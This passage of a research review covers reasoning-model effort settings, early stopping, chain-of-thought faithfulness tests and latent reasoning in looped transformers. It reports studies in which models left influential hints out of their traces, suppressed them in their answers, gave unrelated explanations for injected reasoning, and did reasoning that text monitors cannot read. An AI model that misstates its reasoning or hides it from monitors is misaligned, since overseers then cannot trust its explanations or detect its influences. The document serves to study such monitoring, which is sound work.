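Tests that change the effort setting avoid that problem, and the declines they find look smaller. On *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents on reverse-engineering software, Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. Those scores match 15, 14 and 13 solved challenges out of 29, so the decline may come from just two challenges. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests models on words such as "here", whose meaning depends on the situation.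 It found declines for Claude Opus 4.6 between high and maximum effort and for two Gemini 3 models at lower settings.

Some declines come from the test's token limit. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 did somewhat worse at maximum effort than at its default, but 60 of its 66 runs at maximum effort hit the study's token limit. Claude Opus 5.5 also appeared to do worse at maximum effort, because some of its runs reached the limit without submitting an answer. The decline disappeared when the researchers doubled the limit for those runs.

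On other tasks, extra reasoning makes little difference. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can extract details from images. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to extra-high multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The models had not picked up the right details from the image, so generating more text did not help.

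### Hard problems still need long reasoning

The same models that overthink also depend heavily on reasoning. When Guan and colleagues removed the reasoning traces entirely, average accuracy fell from about 72% to 36%. The nine points lost to overthinking are small compared with that drop.

Current models can gain even more on hard tasks. In a study by Weston and colleagues, an agent designs experiments to measure a material's thermal properties. It uses a simulator that may leave out some of the physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. When physics was missing, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time at default effort and 97% at extra-high, while its median output grew from 3,500 tokens to 47,200. It also identified the missing physics in 92% of runs, up from 35%. GPT-6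 Astra was already at 94% by default and reached 100% at maximum effort, with about six times as many tokens.

Longer reasoning did not help every model. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, yet the ranges it gave contained the true value only 38% of the time. Three other older or open models showed no detectable improvement at their highest settings, though two of them barely reasoned for longer.

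Problems that require long chains of logic show the benefit of longer reasoning most directly, as the theory of serial computation predicts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. On the longest problems in the main test, the model began to fail at low effort but remained nearly perfect at medium and high effort. When the problems were twice that length, the model at high effort still solved 94% in their original wording but only 65% in an equivalent wording.

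Much of the gain from reasoning often comes from the first increase in effort. In the maze tests in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes without reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium.

For agents, the useful amount of work can be far larger. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five of its benchmarks, and more on two hacking tests. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, hacking tasks and a test of command-line work. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. These budgets also cover tool results and repeated submissions, and on the five main benchmarks the study capped the reasoning in each call at 16,000 tokens. The results therefore support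 letting agents do more total work, but are weaker evidence about the effect of making a single trace longer.

### Stopping at the right time

An operator who wants shorter traces without losing these gains can stop a trace early, train the model to write less, or choose how much reasoning to use for each request.

Two common rules for early stopping end the reasoning when confidence in the model's trial answer is high enough or when that answer has stayed the same several times in a row. Min and colleagues applied both rules to complete traces. The answer was wrong at 44% of the stopping points chosen by the confidence rule, and the model would have corrected 42% of those wrong answers had it continued. For the agreement rule, the figures were 64% and 55%. A model that is following a mistaken approach can give the same wrong answer three times before it finds the error.

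Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping after five identical answers roughly halved the length of the traces, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model may find the right answer, switch to a wrong one and later return to the right one, so stopping early can leave it with the wrong answer.

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, checks whether to stop when the reasoning becomes repetitive. A small model compares each step with the one before. When a step adds nothing new, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. It normally stops the reasoning only if the model is very confident in that answer and gives it again at the next repetition. Across five models, this reduced token use by 26.2% with little change in accuracy.

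They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to stop by itself, using the stopping points PUMA had chosen. The table compares these methods with simpler ones from the same study.

| Method | Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when consecutive answers agree | Qwen3-30B | 90.9% | −58.5 |
| Ask for brief reasoning in the prompt | Qwen3-30B | 55.5% | −27.4 |
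| PUMA | Qwen3-30B | 28.2% | +0.8 |
| Train on traces cut at fixed intervals | DeepSeek 7B | 28.3% | −8.9 |
| Train to prefer traces cut by PUMA | DeepSeek 7B | 48.8% | +1.1 |
| Reward correct and short traces, starting from PUMA's stopping points | DeepSeek 7B | 34.9% | +4.0 |

The small gains in accuracy are weak evidence. The averages give the 30 problems of an AIME the same weight as much larger benchmarks, so two or three extra correct answers can raise them noticeably. The model trained to prefer PUMA's shorter traces also lost four points on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because its training problems were all mathematical. The large losses are much clearer and show that saving tokens is easy if accuracy doesn't matter. Longer traces are usually easier to monitor, so shortening them may also make monitoring harder.

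Customers of closed models can't cut off a hidden trace at a chosen step, so their main control is the effort setting. Some services choose for them. GPT-5, for example, sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, according to Wei et al. (2026), in *Exstill*. But a router has to decide before any reasoning exists. Guan and colleagues calculated how few tokens three approaches would need, with perfect hindsight, to match the accuracy of full traces. Choosing between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question would need 71.4% of the tokens, setting a separate token cap for each question would need 35.0%, and stopping each trace individually would need 14.2%. The practical methods they tested fell short of all three limits.

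Too little reasoning effort is a worse mistake than too much, because it can lead to a wrong answer, while too much usually just wastes tokens. Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time at default effort and 80% at low effort. Low effort can still be enough when the model suits the task. On the test of ambiguous words, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at low effort, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.942 at extra-high effort and cost about 18 times as much. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also finds that the best reasoning length varies with the difficulty of the problem. Where software can check the answer, as with a program that has tests, an operator can start at low effort and raise it only after a failure. Otherwise, the operator has to estimate the difficulty in advance.

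## When the written reasoning misstates what produced the answer

A reasoning trace of sensible length can still misstate how the model reached its answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman, and when researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman. Gender influenced the choice, but none of the model's explanations over 100 trials cited it. They cited traits and skills about 84% of the time and age about two-thirds of the time.

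Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. Researchers look for incomplete explanations by planting hints, and for unsound ones by deleting parts of a trace to see whether the written steps affected the answer.

### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written explanations rarely mentioned the features.

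The test now usually has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the traces that acknowledge the hint as a reason for the answer.

faithfulness score = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ switches to the hinted option

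Suppose a model answers 200 questions and, after a hint is added, switches to the hinted option on 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the score is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The other 160 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected the answer.

Some of the 40 switches may be accidents, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The research note *Inference Time Compute: More Faithful?* puts such switching at around 1% to 5%. An accidental switch leaves the model with no influence to acknowledge, so it lowers the score unfairly. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic therefore added a correction in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Luo and colleagues give in this form:

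corrected score = the smaller of (raw score ÷ α) and 1

Here α is the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused. Researchers can estimate it if they assume that accidental switches spread evenly over the options. Suppose each question has four options, and the model also switched eight times to the two options that were neither hinted nor originally chosen. Those eight switches were probably accidents, an average of four per option, so about four of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably accidents too. That makes α = 36 ÷ 40 = 0.9 and the corrected score 25% ÷ 0.9, or about 28%.

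The assumption fails when the hint points to the right answer. A model that got a question wrong and tries again is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and hints that point to wrong answers. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance.

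### How often models acknowledge hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models from early 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including one that described the answer as the product of unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

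Later tests found higher scores for many models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases involving the five text-based types. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the reasoning traces from those cases and classified 69.7% as acknowledging the hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

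Model size hardly predicted the scores, but the type of hint mattered. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that mentioned unauthorized access, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and only 35.5% of those that falsely told the model it had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. If models mainly omitted the influences that would look worst, traces might have acknowledged the unauthorized-access hints least often.

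DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different grader. The two results therefore don't show that the model became more faithful.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords such as "professor". About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The keyword count can't establish that, because answers are short and normally leave out most of the trace. Whatever the cause, a person who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

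In August 2026, researchers reran Anthropic's test on thirty models. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests for its newer models, saying that they hardly used the hints any more. In the rerun, every Claude model still followed hints, although the newer ones followed wrong hints less often than the models in the original study. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones. The median difference was 34 points, which fell to 19 when the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without help.

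For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the traces. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often, and their summaries rarely mentioned the hints. But the raw traces may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out, so these low scores are weak evidence about the reasoning itself.

### The grader changes the score

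Graders disagree about whether a trace acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave the same 10,276 traces to three automated graders. The first searches for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search, then passes the traces without a match to three language models, which vote. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the answer depended on the hint.

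| Grader | All 12 models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 74.4% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Word patterns, then a vote | 82.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness when graded by the patterns and the vote, but seventh when graded by Sonnet. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. A faithfulness ranking may therefore depend as much on the grader as on the models.

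The graders disagreed most about traces where the hint was a professor's opinion. The patterns and the vote credited 97.3% of those traces, and Sonnet credited 53.9%. Sonnet alone rejected 883 traces and alone accepted two. A trace that mentions the professor's view and then argues for the same option on other grounds passes a word search but may fail Sonnet's stricter standard. A bare mention is enough for a monitor that looks for signs of a leaked answer, but a person who wants to know why the model chose D needs to know whether the hint mattered.

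The August 2026 rerun is consistent with this. Claude 3 Opus, an old grader, gave DeepSeek-R1 a score close to Anthropic's original figure, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same traces a much higher score.

Graders can also be inaccurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their automated judge with their own reading of the traces. Only 36% of the traces that the judge credited with a mention really had one, and the judge found only 31% of the real mentions. The judge agreed with their reading 80% of the time, but mentions were rare, so a judge that always answered "no" would probably have agreed about as often.

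Faithfulness scores can also mislead when researchers score only traces that end in a right answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) simulates this practice. In the most extreme simulation, where faithful reasoning without a shortcut succeeded one time in 1,000, 40.6% of nearly 40,000 simulated models were less faithful overall than a reference model but scored higher. When such reasoning succeeded one time in 20, the share fell to 3.6%. The distortion is therefore serious mainly on problems that a model can almost never solve without a shortcut.

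### Deleting steps

A hint test checks for one influence that the researchers chose. It doesn't show whether the model used the rest of the trace. Researchers test that by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues developed this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut each trace short after every sentence and asked the model for an answer, as later studies of overthinking also did. If the answer stops changing before the trace ends, the remaining steps may be after-the-fact rationalisation, written once the conclusion was already settled. They caution that such reasoning can still be faithful, because the stated reasons may be the real ones.

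An unchanged answer may also reflect the model's knowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham et al., 2024) found that weak models often pick the same option, such as A, whatever the question. They look unfaithful because their answers are the same with and without a trace. Once the faithfulness score was corrected for this habit, it closely tracked the models' accuracy (R² = 0.74), which suggests that the test partly measures whether a model can already answer the question. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that answers stay the same mostly when a model's initial belief is strong, and that unfaithful reasoning is more common when that belief is weak.

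Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time and keep everything else. They define two measures:

necessity = deletions that change the answer ÷ number of steps

sufficiency = steps that reproduce the answer on their own ÷ number of steps

Basu and Chakraborty tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 486 medical questions and found that deleting a step of its written reasoning changed the answer only 1.7% of the time. A single step was enough to reproduce the answer 88.9% of the time. They call such reasoning decorative, and found that deleting a step also rarely changed the answer in most of the general-purpose models they tested.

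There are two other explanations for the low figures. The model sees the question again along with the remaining steps, so it can work out the missing part for itself. Bentham et al. raise the related possibility that a capable model already holds the information in a written step and can use it without the text. The trace may also be redundant, as in this invented working for the problem about 17 crates of 24 jars, 39 of them broken:

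| Step | Text | Why deleting it leaves the answer at 369 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408 jars | Step 2 also gives 408 |
| 2 | Check: 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, so 408 jars | Step 1 also gives 408 |
| 3 | 408 − 39 = 369 | Step 4 contains the result |
| 4 | So 369 jars are whole | Step 3 contains the result |

No single deletion changes the answer, so necessity is 0 ÷ 4 = 0%, even if the model used all four steps. This pattern is likely because reasoning models often check their work. Deleting steps 3 and 4 together would be more informative, though the model could still redo the subtraction.

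Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy as an explanation, but their argument contains an error. They reason that if a trace contains *k* independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, deletions changed 0.1% of its answers. They conclude that its traces would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if 0.001 ≤ 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1,000, so a trace with only two routes is consistent with the result. As the jar example shows, two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

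High necessity scores also need careful interpretation. Deleting a step changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time on the reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine step-by-step reasoning. Yet when they showed o4-mini a review together with one of its own steps, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. The software probably failed to find a usable answer in most of these runs, and the same fault could explain the 88% figure. OpenAI also withholds o4-mini's raw trace, so the deleted steps must have come from its visible response.

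If deleting part of the written reasoning reliably changes the answer, that proves the model used the deleted text, but the text may still omit other things that influenced the answer. A deletion that doesn't change the answer proves very little.

### Injecting thoughts

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted made-up reasoning into the traces of three reasoning models. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the answers, which is direct evidence that models use the text in their traces.

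The researchers then asked the models to explain their changed answers, in 30,000 follow-up samples. With the most extreme insertions, the models failed to mention the inserted reasoning more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated explanations instead. Hao and colleagues describe this as a refusal to disclose, and they report that internal activity associated with deception was strong during these explanations. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the inserted text sits among the model's own reasoning, and the model cannot tell that someone else wrote it. Even so, the explanations left out text that had changed the answer, so users cannot count on an accurate reply when they ask a model why it gave an answer.

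*RFEval* (2026) also plants reasoning, in this case an argument for a wrong answer. A model that adopts the argument and answers accordingly gives a wrong answer that follows from its stated reasoning. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* found no detectable relation between accuracy and faithfulness. Bentham et al. used a different measure of faithfulness and found a close relation, so the result depends on which kind of faithfulness a test measures. In either case, buyers can't infer from a high benchmark score that a model's explanations are accurate.

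### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, test models without planting hints or thoughts, so critics can't object that nobody does this in ordinary use. They ask models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. One answer should be yes and the other no.

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. But in one reply it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200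 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the reversed one. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering no and produced reasoning to fit.

The study used 4,834 pairs of questions and ten responses to each question. It counted a pair as unfaithful only if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
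- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were much lower for the reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its budget grew to 64,000 tokens. With the larger budget, it invented facts that supported a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

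Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention 75% of the hints in Anthropic's test, but its reasoning was judged unfaithful on only two of 4,834 question pairs. These rates have different denominators. The hint test counts only cases in which the hint appears to have changed the answer, while the paired-question test counts every pair, including the many for which the model knows the facts. A model may therefore rarely be swayed by a hidden influence and still seldom mention it when it is.

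A contradiction proves that the model did not apply one stable rule to both questions, but it doesn't identify the cause. Changing the order of the names might lead the model to recall different facts, which each trace could then accurately record. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possible but less likely. In some pairs, the model kept its facts constant for one version and altered them for the other, and the researchers could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. They call this evidence preliminary. The test also misses any bias that affects both versions consistently.

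### Is a trace an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues take the sceptical position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). They accept that traces are useful for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to check them against what happens inside the model before anyone relies on them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in August 2025 that traces are informative when the task requires them. The two sides disagree about what it means when a trace omits a hint, and about whether harder tasks force models to write more down.

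Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace without the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A trace compresses a huge computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. The forum post *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests that a trace might omit the hint because reasoning models often settle a multiple-choice question within 500 tokens, when the hint is still close by and restating it would serve little purpose.

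To test whether such traces matter, Zaman and Srivastava paired prompts with traces that would never naturally occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when the prompt contains no hint and the trace was written without one. If adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the same trace raises the probability to 30%, the hint has a direct effect of 20 points. If leaving the hint out but using the trace the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the hint has an indirect effect of 40 points through the trace.

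They found indirect effects even among traces that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect was statistically clear for all three small models in the main study. Results were less uniform in larger models. For Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model they tested, traces written after a hint in the prompt's metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

These experiments show that a trace can omit the hint and still help produce the answer. Such a trace can still be a poor explanation. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for D, and that argument leads it to choose D, the argument helped produce the answer, but someone reading the trace wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion influenced it.

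Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, this chance was close to 90% at *k* = 16 when the hint was the professor's opinion. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would give 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. A deployed model normally writes one trace, so the 13% matters more to its users. When the hints were in metadata or visual markers, generating more traces barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning them.

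This dispute is partly about what "unfaithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava count only misstatements, whereas Luo and colleagues also count omissions. An omission can be as harmful as a misstatement for a rejected job applicant, or for a monitor looking for a particular influence on the answer.

The evidence on harder tasks is thinner. Anthropic concedes that its questions were not difficult enough to require written reasoning, and that models may be unable to hide their real reasoning on harder ones. Yet it also found that models left hints unmentioned more often on harder questions. These statements are compatible because a model can copy a leaked answer letter without any reasoning, however hard the question is. METR's argument therefore depends on how much work it takes to use the hint, not on the difficulty of the question.

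Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger, in *CS2881r Final Project*, a student report from Harvard, varied how hints pointed a model to a wrong answer. They followed an experiment by Emmons and colleagues, using GPT-5 mini and 450 difficult science questions. Some hints gave the wrong letter, some required a calculation to find it, and others offered false reasoning that led to it. Among responses with visible reasoning, the model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint 33% of the time with the plain letter, 15% with the calculation and 12% with the false reasoning.

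This only partly fits METR's argument. The model still explicitly mentioned the more complex hints in only 5% to 6% of responses that included them. Silent use fell mainly because the model followed those hints less often, and more frequent acknowledgement contributed very little. The students could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have omitted mentions that the raw traces contained.

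The tests give Barez and colleagues the stronger case about why a model preferred one answer to another. A model can favour a woman for a nursing job, agree with a professor or lean towards answering no without writing a single step about it. METR's argument applies to plans and calculations that a model can't complete without writing out steps, and it will cover fewer of them as models learn to do more without writing. Harmless-looking written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model did not carry out a complicated scheme than that it was free of a simple bias.

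### Removing influences that the explanation leaves out

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant influences does not always stop them from changing its answers. Luo and colleagues instructed two small models to disregard any opinion in the prompt and decide on the evidence. Some answers still switched to the hinted option, and the explanations acknowledged the hint even less often than without the instruction. The score for acknowledging the hint fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 12% to zero for Gemma-4-12B.

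Their own method changes the question instead. The model answers the question and explains its answer. A second model lists the facts in the question and deletes those that the explanation did not give as reasons for the answer. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation. In the nursing example, the explanation never gives gender as a reason, so the second model deletes it from the question, and gender can no longer affect the choice.

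Luo and colleagues tested the method by measuring the correlation between each factor's real effect on the answer and how often explanations cited it. On questions with planted hints, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. On questions about social stereotypes, the gains were smaller and could have been due to chance. The method was also unreliable when a model attributed its answer to different facts each time, because the second model then deleted different parts of the question.

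The method needs at least two extra model calls for every question, and it can't correct an explanation that cites factors with no influence on the answer. It also treats every fact the explanation leaves out as irrelevant. If a medical explanation omits an allergy that should affect the choice of drug, the second model will delete the allergy before the final answer.

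## Reasoning that is never written down

A model may also leave a step out of its trace because it didn't need to write the step down. Every forward pass does some reasoning inside the model, and a monitor that reads only text cannot detect it. The amount of reasoning that leading models could do this way rose sharply in 2026.

### How far one pass can go

Serial depth is the number of steps a computation must carry out one after another because each step needs the previous step's result. If each layer counts as one step, a single forward pass through a 40-layer model has a depth of 40. Each layer contains several dependent operations, so the depth is higher when counted in operations, at about 400 for GPT-3's 96 layers. Wider layers let a model do more work in parallel but don't increase its serial depth.

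A longer prompt doesn't add steps either. While processing one token, a model can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 31 can use what layer 30 produced for an earlier token, but layer 5 cannot. No chain of dependent steps in this model can therefore be longer than 40 steps, however long the prompt is.

When a model writes down a result, such as the product in 17 × 24 − 39, the next pass can start from it, so a trace of 100 tokens allows a chain of about 4,000 layer steps. The intermediate results have to pass through the written text, which gives a monitor something to read.

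### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth raises the limit without any writing. The model sends a token's internal state through some of its layers several times before it picks the next word. Models built this way are called looped transformers. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, calculate their depth as follows:

effective depth = layers used once + number of loops × looped layers

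Suppose a model has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 four times. Its effective depth is 20 + 4 × 20 = 100 layer steps per token, with no extra text or parameters. The table compares this example with three real models.

| Model | Layers used once | Looped layers | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (ByteDance) | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
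| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 4 | 4 | Up to 64 | Up to 260 |

Depth limits how much sequential work a model can do without writing it down, but a model may not use that capacity well. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Ouro-2.6B wrote between 7,500 and 9,000 tokens per logic puzzle, even though it is very deep for its size.

Developers loop layers mainly to get better performance from a model of a given size. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and hidden reasoning*, explains that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation and key-value cache space as running 44 separate layers once, but needs less memory for the model's parameters. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka also describes a stricter comparison, which kept computation per token, total parameters and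 cache size about equal and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training.

Looping happens within a single token. When the last loop ends, the model still picks a word, and only that word goes back to the bottom layer. Other designs feed the model's internal state, the list of numbers from its top layer, into the next pass in place of a word. Depth then builds up from pass to pass, as it does in a written trace, so 100 passes through a 40-layer model allow a chain of about 4,000 layer steps and leave no text. People who fear this kind of opaque reasoning often call it "neuralese".

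Kahn also uses the word for looped models, and mistakenly writes that their only natural-language output is the final answer. Looped models can write traces like any other reasoning model, and Ouro-Thinking does.

Some designs fall between the two. In one from August 2026, the next pass receives both the chosen word and the previous top-layer state. According to Raschka, a small base model built this way wrote shorter traces on MATH-500 without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after its developers trained it to follow instructions.

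Looping may give monitors extra information. A model that can stop after any loop must be able to produce a token at that point, so its state after each loop is partly readable. In an informal test of Ouro-2.6B, more than 95% of tokens came out the same after every loop. A monitor could focus on the tokens that changed, although it couldn't tell from the change alone why it happened.

### Measuring reasoning without text

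Researchers measure no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any intermediate reasoning, with a time horizon. The no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately. For example, a model with a three-minute horizon can immediately answer half of the problems that would take a person three minutes.

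To estimate it, researchers collect problems, work out how long a person would need for each, and record which ones the model solves without a trace. They correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and then fit a curve such as this one:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of h = 3 minutes and s = 0.5, the model would solve 67% of 45-second tasks, 50% of three-minute tasks and 33% of 12-minute tasks. When s is small the curve is nearly flat, so a few extra right answers can move the 50% point a long way.

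In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt used competition mathematics to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes without chain of thought, and that such horizons double every nine months. Instead of timing people, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 how long the median AIME participant would need for each problem, and thinks that real timings would be better.

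*Think Fast* (2026) covered a much wider range of tasks, including puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage. It found that the horizon doubled about once a year and estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

### How far GPT-6 Astra gets

GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks from the *Think Fast* collection, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. One benchmark tests serial reasoning fairly directly by asking for a chain of lookups in which each result is needed to find the next. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5.5 got 63% of these right and Astra got them all, including chains of ten lookups. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 28% and Astra 92%. Other puzzles remained hard for Astra, which solved 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKens (number grids with arithmetic constraints).

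The near-perfect scores make the horizon hard to calculate, because fitting the curve requires failures on long tasks to show where success drops off. The researchers tried several remedies, and the resulting estimates varied widely.

| Model and method | Tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Greenblatt) | Competition mathematics | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (*Think Fast*) | Mixed | 3 minutes |
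| Astra, ordinary curve | Mixed | 2.5 hours |
| Astra, without the benchmarks it had nearly mastered | Mixed | 9 minutes |
| Astra, with ten imaginary benchmarks that it fails | Mixed | 19 minutes |
| Best earlier model (AI Security Institute) | Mathematics | At most about 6 minutes |
| Astra (AI Security Institute) | Mathematics | About 40 minutes |

The 2.5-hour figure is very uncertain, with a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound. For the 19-minute figure, the researchers assumed that Astra would fail every question on ten invented benchmarks lasting 2 to 96 hours. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. A critic objected that the invented failures largely determine this result, and that Astra might well solve half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered biases the estimate the other way, since it discards many of the model's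 successes. The evidence is therefore better for a horizon of at least eight or nine minutes than for any particular upper limit.

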